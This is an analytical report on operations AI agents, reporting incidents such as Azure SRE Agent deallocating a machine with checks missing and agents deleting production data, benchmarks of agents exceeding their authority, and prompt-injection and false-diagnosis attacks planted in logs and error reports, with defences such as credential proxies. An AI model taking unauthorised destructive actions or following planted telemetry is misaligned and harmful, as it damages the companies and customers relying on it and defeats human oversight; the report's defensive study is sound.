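In Microsoft's own incident, the company had instructed Azure SRE Agent to deallocate virtual machines (stop them and release the hardware they run on) after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check, but the agent deallocated the machine anyway. Microsoft explains that the agent had matched the situation to a memory of an earlier case in which deallocation had been safe.

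The permission to act was conditional. If *c*₁ to *c*₅ stand for "this check has passed", the agent had authority only if

$$c_1 \land c_2 \land c_3 \land c_4 \land c_5$$

was true. A check that nobody has completed is not a pass, so the shutdown was unauthorised even if the machine was idle and would have passed all five. The memory could not fill the gap, because it was about a different occasion.

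Microsoft sums up the case as "Right authority, wrong action". That is fair if "authority" means the credential, which was valid, but the instruction to deallocate did not cover a machine with two checks missing.

Microsoft says the action also went through a path that its approval policy did not intercept. An approval gate might have stopped it, but only if the approver could see the results of the checks. An engineer who saw only the deallocation request would have had little reason to refuse it, because the machine was due to be deallocated.

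Ordinary software could have enforced this rule. The harness could record the result of each check and block the deallocation request until it had recorded five passes. This works as long as the company can write down the conditions in advance and each has a clear answer. It is harder for a condition such as "no important service depends on this machine".

Microsoft is building a more general guard, separate from the agent's reasoning loop, that assesses the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Low-risk actions with current evidence go ahead, and actions with insufficient evidence go to a person. Microsoft describes this guard as the least settled part of its design. For now, the agent can read without approval but needs approval to make changes, and deletions are blocked.

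### The Cost Explorer dispute

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they are spending, was interrupted in one of Amazon's 39 cloud regions. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, caused the interruption. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study for the security company Cyera, says that an internal agent decided to delete and recreate part of a production environment while troubleshooting, which caused an outage of about 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI.

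The case against the agent runs as follows:

- The agent was working on a production environment.
- It chose to delete and recreate part of that environment.
- Cost Explorer would have kept running if it had chosen something else.
- Therefore the agent's choice caused the interruption.

Amazon's argument has one premise that the company leaves unstated, given here in brackets:

- Somebody had misconfigured a role.
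- (A correctly configured role would have prevented the change.)
- Any other developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem with that role.
- Therefore the cause was user error and not AI.

In its statement, Amazon does not deny that an agent deleted the environment, so the premises on both sides could all be true. If so, the interruption had two causes, the agent's choice and the incorrect role, and correcting either would have prevented it. Amazon would then be right that the role was a cause, but "not AI" would not follow. A person could also have deleted the environment, but to show how likely that was, Amazon would need data on how often engineers with the same access choose such a drastic repair. Likewise, the newspaper can't show from a single case that an agent is more likely to do this than an engineer.

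Amazon's argument is stronger on responsibility. A program can't answer for its actions, and the people who grant it access decide how much damage it can do. But "user error" covers only the people who set up the role. The makers of an agent that repairs a fault by deleting a live environment also bear some responsibility. Amazon is both user and maker here, and has a commercial reason to prefer the explanation that doesn't involve its product.

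After the interruption, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production. This fits Amazon's explanation, but a company that distrusted the agent's judgement might have done the same. Amazon also says that it received no customer inquiries about the interruption, and that the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS is false.

Amazon's statement doesn't make clear whether the deletion was authorised. If an engineer had read the plan and accepted it, the deletion was an authorised mistake. If nobody had asked for it or approved it, it was the same kind of action as the one at PocketOS.

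### Reversibility and extent

Two separate questions determine how serious an action is. Reversibility is how fully and how quickly staff can restore the earlier state. Extent is how many systems, records and people the action affects. The web shop could face any combination:

| | Small extent | Large extent |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to reverse** | Restarting one copy of the checkout program | Changing a setting on every server, with the old value saved |
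| **Hard to reverse** | Deleting the only record of one order | Deleting the orders table and its backups |

Narrow roles and separate environments limit how much an AI tool can change. Backups and delayed deletion make changes easier to reverse, but the site can still go down for every customer while staff restore the data.

A backup's usefulness depends on its age and where it is stored. PocketOS got working again from a three-month-old copy, but that copy lacked the records from those three months. Even a recent copy is no help if the credential that deletes the data can also delete the copy, which was Crane's complaint about keeping backups on the same volume as the data.

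With delayed deletion, the provider marks data for removal and waits before destroying it. Abdelwahab had described how Railway's software did this by default, working out a deletion time and scheduling the removal. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds, but the API, which the agent used, had no delay. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost a volume. In a thread on Railway's support forum, a Railway employee explained that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent (*Postgress volume lost* (2026)).

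Yet Railway did recover PocketOS's volume, from copies that customers could not see. Whether an action can be reversed can thus depend on what the provider can and will do, and a customer may learn this only afterwards. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API, as it announced on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

A delay works only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes, because a missing production database is hard to overlook. If the web shop's agent deleted last year's tax records on a Friday evening, 48 hours might pass before anyone opened the folder. Restoring data also doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

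### Why incident counts give no rate

Halamish and Tokarev began with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the reports, reviewed the results by hand, and verified 344 incidents relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm with no attacker involved.

The three main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, 218 in total, so some incidents may appear twice. Deletion of data or code is the most common type of real-world damage by either count, with 65 incidents in the text and 69 in the chart. For financial harm, the figures are 19 in the text and 10 in the chart. In almost all of the deletion cases, a coding agent had access to a command line or code repository and could run destructive commands without confirmation.

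This helps a company decide what to guard against first, but it doesn't show how likely an incident is. Calculating a rate would require the total number of agent runs, including those where nothing went wrong. The 188 incidents would mean a rate of about one in 5,300 if there had been a million runs, but about one in 5.3 million if there had been a billion. Nobody knows the real number of runs, and the count of 188 is incomplete. Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that their sources favour public and dramatic cases, so the collection will miss those where an agent changes the wrong setting and an engineer quietly changes it back.

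For the same reason, the lack of confirmation steps in the deletion cases suggests that such steps help, but not how much. Measuring that would require knowing how many agents run without them and cause no damage. Halamish and Tokarev also found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which they attribute to agents having more freedom to act. More users and more press attention would produce a similar rise.

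Adding up incidents from several collections would make the total less reliable, because the same incident can be counted more than once. The PocketOS deletion is in Cyera's study, the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, whose entry lists three reports. Much of the coverage is based on Crane's post, so agreement between entries is weak confirmation, and an early error can spread to all of them.

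Adversa AI, another security company, describes nine public cases in fourteen months in which coding agents destroyed data. Perhaps half involved users who had switched off safety features. The agent was usually performing an ordinary operation, such as clearing a cache, and the damage came from details like the way the command line interpreted a file path. An engineer's approval to clear a cache does not cover anything else the command happens to delete.

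### Tests without an attacker

Controlled tests can measure how often agents exceed ordinary requests, whereas incident collections lack a count of all the tasks attempted. Four teams ran such tests in 2026. In May, *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding products. In July, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from DevOps, the combined work of developing software and running it. In October, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) covered office work, and *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered ten fields, from software to healthcare.

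| Test | Size | What counted as overreach | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | 500 scenarios, about 7,500 runs | Changes, or reads of sensitive files, outside the task | 0.2% to 27.7%, depending on product and model |
| Ji and colleagues | 69 types of task, each in 32 wordings | Acting on the wrong target or more widely than necessary | 27.0% to 46.3%, depending on product and model |
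| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | 201 tasks, 11 models | Any change outside the permitted set | 15.2% overall |
| Zhang and colleagues | 286 tasks, 6,864 runs | An action listed in advance as outside the request | 19.2% overall |

All four tests let the agent take the forbidden action in a sandbox and then examine what it did. *Task Success Is Not Enough* defines the overreach as

$$D = W \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

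where *W* is the set of changes the agent made, and the two *A* sets contain the changes the user authorised and some routine bookkeeping. Anything left over is unauthorised. In one task, for example, the agent has to answer a customer's email about an outage. If it also comments on the linked internal ticket, that comment is in *D*. When a request is ambiguous, the authorised set is empty, because the agent should ask before it changes anything.

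These percentages don't predict how often agents will overreach in ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to go beyond its authorisation in one of them, but their tasks were built from 44 documented cases of overreach. Qu and colleagues kept only scenarios in which a scripted cautious agent fell into fewer traps than a scripted reckless one. Tests like these are better for showing what makes overreach more or less common.

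Ji and colleagues' test most closely resembles operations AI. Its tasks include rolling back releases, silencing alerts and restarting programs, and the agents ran without a confirmation step. The boundary-crossing rates in the paper's abstract, 55.8% to 67.8%, count only the runs in which the agent acted. The lower figures in the table cover every run.

Naming the target made the largest difference. When the instruction identified the exact object, agents did what the user intended and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs where they acted, compared with 8.6% for the vaguest references, such as "the old one". The agents often picked a plausible candidate instead of asking which one the user meant.

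Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would affect a shared or production system and be impossible to undo (64.0% of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5%). The experiment changed extent and reversibility together, so it can't separate their effects.

Overreach was most common on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring tasks, where agents acted too widely in 77.2% of runs. On tasks outside live operations, the rate was between 14.4% and 37.6%. Ji and colleagues explain that a change to routing or alerting often goes through a shared mechanism, so an edit meant for one service affects others. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4, and stronger models may do better. But Zhang and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, and still found average rates of 15.4% to 23.7% per model on their own tasks. Giving the models more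 time to reason made almost no difference.

The harness can matter more than the model. In Qu and colleagues' test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and 1.1% inside OpenHands, which asks before it continues. OpenHands still completed more tasks, averaging 74.8% across the models run in both harnesses, compared with 69.9% for Claude Code.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. Asking may not have caused the difference, since agents may ask more often in situations where they would have been careful anyway. The simulated user also answered every question and refused every forbidden proposal, which most companies can't expect of an engineer working in the middle of the night.

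Written instructions had less reliable effects. When Qu and colleagues removed the statement of what the agent was allowed to do from 76 hand-picked scenarios, overreach by the model GLM-4.6 in Claude Code rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. In the larger set of scenarios, where other features varied too, the difference was 2.6 percentage points. *Task Success Is Not Enough* told every model to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks.

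A finished task is also poor evidence that the agent stayed within its limits. In the same study, 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal included an unauthorised change. If the web shop judges its agent by how many faults it fixes, it will count runs like these as successes.

Most of these tasks had a permitted solution, but a real fault may not have one. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell and Harley, 2026) contains 30 security-testing tasks in which the agent could reach its goal only by breaking the stated limits. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, and its rate of staying within the limits was 35.6 points higher. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but a more capable model evidently doesn't have to overstep its limits more often. An operations agent faces the same problem when the only repair that would work is one it has no authority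 to make. It should then leave the fault unrepaired and message the on-call engineer.

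## Manipulated telemetry: when outsiders write what the agent reads

The web shop's developers have good reason to log what visitors type into the search box, because an engineer can't fix a failed search without knowing what the visitor searched for. Pasquini and colleagues point out that well-designed applications record errors in enough detail to investigate them. That detail often includes the web address someone requested or the username they tried to log in with.

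Manivannan and Alharthi (2026), in *Agentic Cloud Decoys*, divide the fields of a cloud log into two kinds. The provider determines some, such as which credential made a request. The requester supplies others, such as the name of the requested file, and the provider copies these unchanged. The researchers built an agent that investigates intrusions and groups records using only the fields the provider determines. However, they let it pass the requester's fields to its model without the safeguards they consider necessary for production use.

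Protecting logs from tampering doesn't solve this problem. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed a record since the system wrote it, but if the record contains a stranger's false statement, the signature only confirms that the system copied the statement correctly.

### Planted commands and false diagnoses

Outsiders can use this text to plant a command that the agent drop its task and do something else, which is what most people mean by prompt injection. They can also plant a false diagnosis, so that the agent keeps trying to repair the shop but mistakes a harmful change for the remedy. For instance, they might blame the slow pages on the database's version, so that going back to an older version with known security holes seems sensible. Pasquini and colleagues call this second method "adversarial reward-hacking", because it offers the agent an easy way to finish its task.

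A command to the reader is out of place in a log, so a model or filter has a fair chance of noticing it. But a false diagnosis looks much like the notes engineers leave for each other. To reject it, the agent has to check it against other evidence, such as whether anyone has changed the database lately. A false diagnosis may also include a command to run as the repair.

### The experiment on AIOpsLab

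Pasquini and colleagues posted their study in August 2025 and published it at USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, in 2026. They used AIOpsLab, a research benchmark that supplies realistic applications and agents to look after them. The experiment combined:

- three applications: a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking site;
- two agent designs: ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and Flash, which adds supervision of the workflow and lessons from past failures;
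- two OpenAI models: GPT-4o, in a version from August 2024, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025;
- three harmful repairs: adding an untrusted source of software, going back to a vulnerable version of a program, and weakening a security setting.

That makes 36 combinations. The team ran each one five times, for 180 runs, and reset the application before every run. They acted as outsiders, without privileged access or knowledge of which agent or model they were facing. An attack counted as successful if the agent's repair matched the harmful one.

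| What varied | Attacker's success rate |
|---|---|
| Application | Social network 97%, online shop 92%, hotel site 82% |
| Agent design | ReAct 91%, Flash 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o 96%, GPT-4.1 84% |
| Harmful repair | Older version 93%, untrusted source 88%, weaker setting 88% |

The paper reports an overall success rate of 90%, or 162 successes, and every row of the table is consistent with this total. But a separate chart of the failures shows 20, not 18: two on the social network, five on the shop and 13 on the hotel site. By that count, the overall rate is 88.9% and the rate for the hotel site is 78%. Both extra failures are on the hotel site, and they don't change the conclusion.

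The hotel site was harder to attack because its telemetry contained no outside text except the web addresses people had requested, and the standard encoding of those addresses garbled the planted text. The shop recorded the least outside text, about six records for every 100 requests the researchers sent, compared with 22 on the hotel site and 75 on the social network, but the attack on the shop still succeeded in 92% of runs. Recording only a little outside text therefore doesn't make a company much safer if the agent can read that text clearly.

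GPT-4.1 was more likely than GPT-4o to ignore the planted text, which often looked out of place in the surrounding record. Flash with GPT-4.1 was the most resistant combination, but the attack still succeeded in 82% of runs against it. In a smaller test of the same combination, the agent checked for problems on a schedule instead of responding to an alert, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

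Ordinary planted commands did much worse. The team tried ten well-known ones against the social network, using ReAct and GPT-4o, and none succeeded. In just over half of the runs, the agent identified the text as malicious and suggested countermeasures. Trying ten commands three times each should make 30 runs, but the published percentages fit 28. With no successes in 28 runs, the true success rate could be as high as about 10%. Most of the commands were crude, and several had nothing to do with running a website, so the result doesn't show that a better-disguised command would fail.

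Filters designed to detect planted commands missed most false diagnoses. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none, and DataSentinel, an academic detector, caught 15%. None of the three flagged clean text.

### How far the result carries over

The 90% figure measures how often the agents proposed a bad repair. Where an engineer carries out or approves repairs, the attack succeeds only if the engineer also accepts the proposal. The engineer might, because the agents often added accurate details about the system to the false diagnosis, which made it more convincing.

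The applications had no real fault, only the errors that the researchers' own requests had caused. In a real incident, the agent would also find evidence of the true cause and might believe it over the planted explanation, which would lower the attack's success rate. But a real attacker can try again after a failure, and one success may be enough.

The researchers used another OpenAI model, o4-mini, to judge whether each repair matched the attacker's. They checked 20 of its judgments by hand and found no mistakes, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%. Even at that rate, most of the attacks would still have succeeded.

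A bigger limitation is that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are both well behind the models companies use today, and the gap between the two suggests that newer models may resist better. The agents also came from a benchmark and had shell access, while many commercial agents have narrower tools, and nobody had prepared these agents for this kind of attack.

### Tests on newer models

In April 2026, *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models with text planted in cloud logs, error reports and similar records. Unlike in the earlier experiment, every planted text contained a specific command, usually presented as the documented fix for an error, so most fell between a plain command and a false diagnosis. Each model was given each of the 32 texts five times. Shah's harness intercepted the commands, so none of them ran.

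To see what the models would do without an attacker, Shah also gave them ten harmless records, five times each. The table shows how often each model tried to run a dangerous command when its instructions allowed it to fix problems:

| Model | The planted command, word for word | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
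| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The planted text affected Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the first column suggests it was immune. Sonnet tried dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the attacks and never with the harmless records. Claude Opus 4.6 was about as likely to try a dangerous command without an attack as with one, so the planted text may explain only part of its 15.6%. Opus recognised 80% of the attacks and Sonnet recognised 72%, so a model can notice planted text and still do something dangerous. In one case Gemini 2.5 Pro removed the suspicious part of a planted command and tried to run the rest, which would have changed a production setting.

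Some of the harmless records described old incidents and the commands that had fixed them. An agent that treats such a record as an instruction may run those commands on a new fault, even when no attacker is involved.

GPT-4o was tested in both studies, with consistent results. It resisted an obvious planted command in all five attempts but ran one disguised as a company procedure in all five. Its overall rate was lower than in the AIOpsLab experiment, though Shah used a stricter measure that required the exact command.

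The filters did no better than before. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 texts and Google's caught none, although both caught the same texts when they appeared without the surrounding log format. Amazon's filter doesn't inspect the results of tool calls. Shah got much better results by telling the models to report their findings and not carry out any fixes. Seven of the eight then ran the planted command in less than 2% of attempts, though Llama 3.3 still ran it in 30%. The test counted only commands, so even a model that never ran the planted command could still have given a false diagnosis in its report.

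Shah tested no commercial agents, and some of the eight models were already old. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (May 2026) tested AI security analysts on logs containing planted text, but it adds little on either point because it used only gpt-4o-mini and gave the model no tools.

### Cases in commercial products

The weakness does exist in commercial products. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) reports that outsiders could put text in a customer's logs that changed how Google's assistant for cloud customers summarised them, for example by adding a link to a fraudulent page. Customers saw the planted text only if they opened the full log entry. Tenable, a security company, reported the flaw to Google in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it had fixed it. The assistant no longer shows working links in its log summaries,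 but that wouldn't stop planted text from causing a false diagnosis.

A larger case, from June 2026, involved coding agents that read error reports from Sentry, a service that collects them from companies' software. Sentry has to accept reports from website visitors' browsers, so the identifier for sending them is public. The security company Tenet sent fake error reports containing harmless test code. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran the code. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* explains that the agents couldn't tell Tenet's text from real guidance and ran the code with the developer's full privileges. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that they did so even when told to ignore such content.

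Tenet had identified 2,388 organisations with exposed identifiers, but nobody knows how many of them had an agent that read the reports. Tenet offers a tool against these attacks, so it benefits from the publicity. The case still shows that planted telemetry works on agents in ordinary use in 2026. Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem. Given how filters performed in the two studies, it may not catch much beyond the texts it was written for.

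### Removing strangers' text

Pasquini and colleagues' own defence, AIOpsShield, removes all text that outsiders could have supplied, whether or not it looks suspicious.

Before the agent goes into service, the defender enters a harmless marker wherever the public can enter text, then searches the telemetry for it. A stranger can write to any field where the marker appears. A language model drafts a template for each kind of record, showing where that field begins and ends, and a person should check the drafts. The social network needed 84 templates, the hotel site 12 and the shop 132.

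Once the agent is running, the defence uses the templates to replace the text in those fields with neutral labels before the model reads it. A username might become "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused 50 errors. Engineers can still read the original text.

When the team repeated the attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded. But the test favoured the defence, which finds the fields with the same software that the attack used to reach them. An attacker who finds a field that the software missed could still get text through. The team considers this unlikely, since defenders know their own system better than outsiders do, but the shop's developers would have to check again whenever a new release changed what the programs record. The defence also can't handle records without a regular structure, and it doesn't cover other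 sources, such as a malicious tool.

To test whether the defence made diagnosis worse, the team ran Flash with GPT-4.1 on 12 tasks, three times each, with no attack. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the defence and 17 with it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) says the defence blocks the attacks "without hurting normal performance", but the test doesn't support a claim that strong. In five of the 12 tasks the agent failed every run with or without the defence, so the defence couldn't have made those results worse. All 12 tasks also came from two kinds of fault, a wrong port number and a missing database user, and an engineer can diagnose both without reading anything a visitor typed.

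Some faults depend on what a visitor typed. If the web shop's checkout crashed whenever a buyer's surname contained an apostrophe, an agent that saw labels in place of names could tell that certain buyers always caused a crash, but not what they had in common. The same goes for a search term that is too long, or an address in an alphabet the program can't read. An agent investigating an attack on the shop would not see the attacker's own words, which may be the best evidence. The harness could instead pass on a description of the text, such as its length and the kinds of characters in it. The agent could then identify the apostrophe problem, and strangers still couldn't write whole sentences to the model.

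He and Yu (2026), in *Agent-Native Telemetry*, propose keeping the text but storing it separately. Their system records events as short, typed entries, such as a program changing from running to failed. Free text goes into another store, and if the entries aren't enough, the agent can fetch a particular piece, which the system marks as untrusted. The tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024. None of 50 attempted injections worked in either version of the system, though with only 50 attempts the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. Claude also diagnosed faults more accurately with the system than with ordinary structured logs.

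This system would make the apostrophe easier to find, since the agent could ask for the surnames. But once it asks, the risk returns, because the only remaining protection is a label that the model may ignore. A company would also have to change how its programs record events, which is much more work than putting a filter in front of the agent.

### AWS's division of responsibility

AWS gives its customers most of the responsibility for what its DevOps Agent reads. AWS commits to protecting the data the agent has retrieved, the agent's built-in tools and the infrastructure it runs on. Customers must keep the connected sources trustworthy and allow only trusted users to access the systems that supply the agent's input, including those that produce logs and tickets.

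One argument for this division is that AWS doesn't write the web shop's programs and can't know which of their log fields contain visitors' text. The shop's developers can find out and can change what the programs record.

A public service can't limit access in this way, though. The shop's visitors use a system that produces logs, and the shop can't admit only people it trusts. AWS's list of configurations that increase the risk mentions people with authorised access to the cloud account or connected tools who could alter logs or tags. It doesn't mention strangers who can affect the logs through a browser without that access.

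Customers also cannot clean up all the telemetry themselves. AWS's CloudTrail service records requests to a customer's cloud account, and DevOps Agent may read those records. Manivannan and Alharthi point out that some fields in the records contain whatever the requester chose to send. AWS decides the format of the records, so it is better placed than its customers to separate those fields before its agent reads them.

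AWS also lists safeguards against prompt injection, including classifiers meant to detect it. Neither Pasquini and colleagues nor Shah tested these classifiers, but the filters they tested missed most of the planted text. The limits on the agent's built-in tools are a firmer safeguard. If a stranger's text misled the agent about the shop's database, the agent could recommend the older version but couldn't install it with those tools.

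The shop can meet a narrower condition by deciding which fields to trust. Its developers could put visitors' text in a separate log that the agent can't read, and give the agent only error codes, times and order numbers. When a fault depends on what a visitor typed, an engineer would have to check that log.

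## Credentials and authority: what the agent holds and on whose behalf it acts

Most credentials the web shop's agent uses are bearer credentials, which work for anyone who presents them. If a planted log entry or a mistake causes the agent to take a harmful action, the damage depends on which credentials it can reach and whose permissions they carry.

### Using a credential and possessing it

A program uses a credential if its requests go out with that credential attached. It possesses the credential if it can also read and copy it, and present it elsewhere later. In ordinary software the difference often matters little, because a program that loads a key from a file does with the key only what its code specifies.

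*CapSeal* (2026), a design for keeping secrets away from agents, calls bearer credentials unsafe in any component that has external connections and can be steered by external text. An operations agent has both properties. Its model can copy a key into a search term, a ticket or a log entry even if nobody programmed it to.

Suppose the shop keeps a GitHub token in a file the agent can read. The token never expires and covers every repository the shop owns. The shop also blocks certain commands in the harness and requires approval for releases, but each rule covers only one route to GitHub. An agent with the token can send the same request by another route, and GitHub will accept it, because nothing in the request shows that the shop wanted a person to approve it. At PocketOS, a token for managing web domains was enough to delete a database.

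AWS describes a gap of this kind in its own controls. A customer can write a policy that blocks deletions made through an AWS-managed MCP server, but the policy doesn't apply if the agent also has a command line and uses it to send the deletion straight to AWS with the engineer's credentials. AWS advises customers to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, and to grant permissions based on how much damage they could accept.

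Shorter token lifetimes help, but less against an agent than against a human thief. An agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, so it has plenty of time to do damage before a one-hour token expires.

### How Microsoft moved the credentials out of reach

An early version of Azure SRE Agent obtained its own credential, outside the harness's control. Microsoft concluded that more checks on the same machine would not have solved the problem, because the agent could read and interfere with them.

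The redesigned agent has two parts. One, which Microsoft trusts, holds the reasoning loop, the policies and the credentials. The other runs the tools and any code the model writes in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel (the core of an operating system). Microsoft chose this over containers, a lighter kind of isolation, because containers share the kernel of the machine they run on. Inside the virtual machine the agent can freely install packages, start programs and inspect files, but it can't reach the software that controls what it is allowed to do.

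The tools inside the virtual machine still have to log in to other systems, and Microsoft didn't rewrite them. When git requests a GitHub credential in the usual way, it receives a placeholder, a string that doesn't work anywhere else. Git's request to GitHub then goes through a proxy outside the virtual machine, which checks the request, replaces the placeholder with a short-lived real credential and forwards it. GitHub receives an ordinary login, and the real credential never enters the virtual machine's files or memory, or the text the model reads.

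Suppose the shop's agent has written a fix for the checkout bug, and an engineer has agreed that it may push the fix (upload it) to a new branch of the shop's checkout repository. A branch is a separate line of changes that doesn't affect the live code until someone merges it. Four limits apply to the placeholder:

| Limit | What the proxy allows | What the proxy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The push that asked for the credential | Another command later in the session |
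| One destination | The checkout repository | The shop's other repositories, or a public page on GitHub |
| One operation | Adding the fix to that branch | Changing who has access to the repository |
| One use | The first request | The same request sent again |

If the placeholder was issued for call *c*, destination *d* and operation *o*, the proxy supplies a credential for a request *r* only when

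$$\text{call}(r)=c \ \land\ \text{dest}(r)=d \ \land\ \text{op}(r)=o \ \land\ n=0$$

where *n* is the number of times the agent has already used the placeholder.

With these limits, an attacker who tricked the agent into publishing its placeholder would gain nothing. The agent could still push a bad fix to the right branch, because that request passes all four tests. A single-use placeholder also does not guarantee that the agent will use an approval only once. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research in which agents that retried a task or resumed after a crash carried out one approved action several times, using a new single-use token each time. To prevent this, the system that issues the tokens had to count how often the agent had used each approval.

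Microsoft has described this design but has not published tests of it. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a similar arrangement in a product called Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code named a connection and completed a call that required a login without holding a reusable credential, and unrelated addresses received no credential. The researchers used only their own account and sent only read requests to outside services. The test therefore shows that the separation can work, but not how well it resists a determined attacker.

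*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes the same idea in healthcare. An audit had found credentials scattered through settings files, some of which any user of the machine could read. The new design puts a proxy beside each agent to hold the credentials. Someone who takes over the agent can't obtain the credentials, but can send requests through the proxy for as long as they control the agent, within the proxy's limits on rate, destination and size. Other controls are therefore needed to prevent misuse of the credentials.

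*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) proposes a common design for credential brokers, in which one component decides whether to grant access and another delivers the credential. The paper is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the body that sets internet standards, and it expires on 30 September 2026.

### The confused deputy

A proxy can check that a push goes to the right repository, but it also matters who wanted the push. Security researchers call a program with broad authority a "confused deputy" when someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them.

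The term "confused deputy" comes from the programmer Norm Hardy's story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could choose a file for its debugging output. One user chose a billing file in the protected directory, and the compiler overwrote it using its own permission, which the user did not have.

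*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) states the definition formally. For a user *U*, a deputy *D* and a right *r* over an object *o*, the deputy is confused if

$$(o,r) \notin \text{Priv}(U), \qquad (o,r) \in \text{Priv}(D)$$

and *D* exercises that right as a consequence of a request from *U*. Nobody has to steal or forge anything. The compiler's permission was real, and naming an output file was an ordinary request.

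An agent can reveal data to someone who isn't authorised to see it just because that person asks. In an example from *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for its administrative work, so it looks up the salaries and answers.

The older remedies were to send the deputy a permission with each request, or to program it to check whose authority it was using. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) argues that neither is enough for a language model. Both need a deputy that can reliably tell instructions from data, which a model can't do. A model may also treat identical requests differently. The paper concludes that a security argument can't rely on the model's judgement, and that the authority has to be out of the model's reach. A model that usually refuses improper requests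 still prevents some accidents, but it may not refuse the next one.

An operations agent is especially exposed because a whole team shares it. Microsoft's design distinguishes readers, who can only watch; users, who can chat; operators, who manage shared settings; and administrators, who can approve high-privilege actions. The product's current roles, in Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, differ a little:

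| Role | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | View conversations, logs and incidents | Chat or request actions |
| Standard User | Chat, run diagnostics, request actions, upload documents, schedule tasks | Approve actions |
| Author | Create custom agents and response plans | Chat or approve actions |
| Administrator | Approve actions, manage connections, delete resources | No restrictions listed |

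Roles in Azure SRE Agent control what a person can do with the agent. Microsoft enforces them on its servers, so a request that a person's role doesn't allow fails even if the web page lets them click the button. The same person has separate permissions in the company's cloud account. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the agent first checks whether its own identity has the permission it needs and, if so, uses it. That procedure doesn't check whether the person asking also has the permission.

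If nothing else prevents it, a Standard User at the web shop could therefore ask the agent about a log that they aren't allowed to open. The approval gate wouldn't stop this, because reading a log changes nothing. According to Microsoft's account of the redesign, the caller's role determines which resources and credentials a session can reach. This would close the gap if the limits also reflected the caller's permissions in the cloud account.

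### A junior engineer's saved instruction

Shared memory can separate the request from its effect by weeks. Suppose the web shop's agent saves what staff tell it and uses those notes in everyone's sessions:

1. During a sale in March, checkout slows down. A manager decides that, for one afternoon, the shop can skip the check that an item is in stock.
2. A junior engineer tells the agent to remember this. The engineer's own role doesn't allow changes to that setting.
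3. The harness condenses the conversation into a note: when checkout is slow, turn off the stock check. The note leaves out the manager, the engineer and the time limit.
4. In May, an administrator asks the agent to deal with a slow checkout. The agent finds the note and treats it as company policy.
5. The session has the administrator's permissions, so the agent can change the setting. The shop starts selling goods it doesn't have.

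The junior engineer meant well, but after they had gone home, their instruction led to a change they had no authority to make. If the agent made the change without asking, it was unauthorised. If the administrator approved it, it was authorised, but the administrator had relied on a policy that didn't exist.

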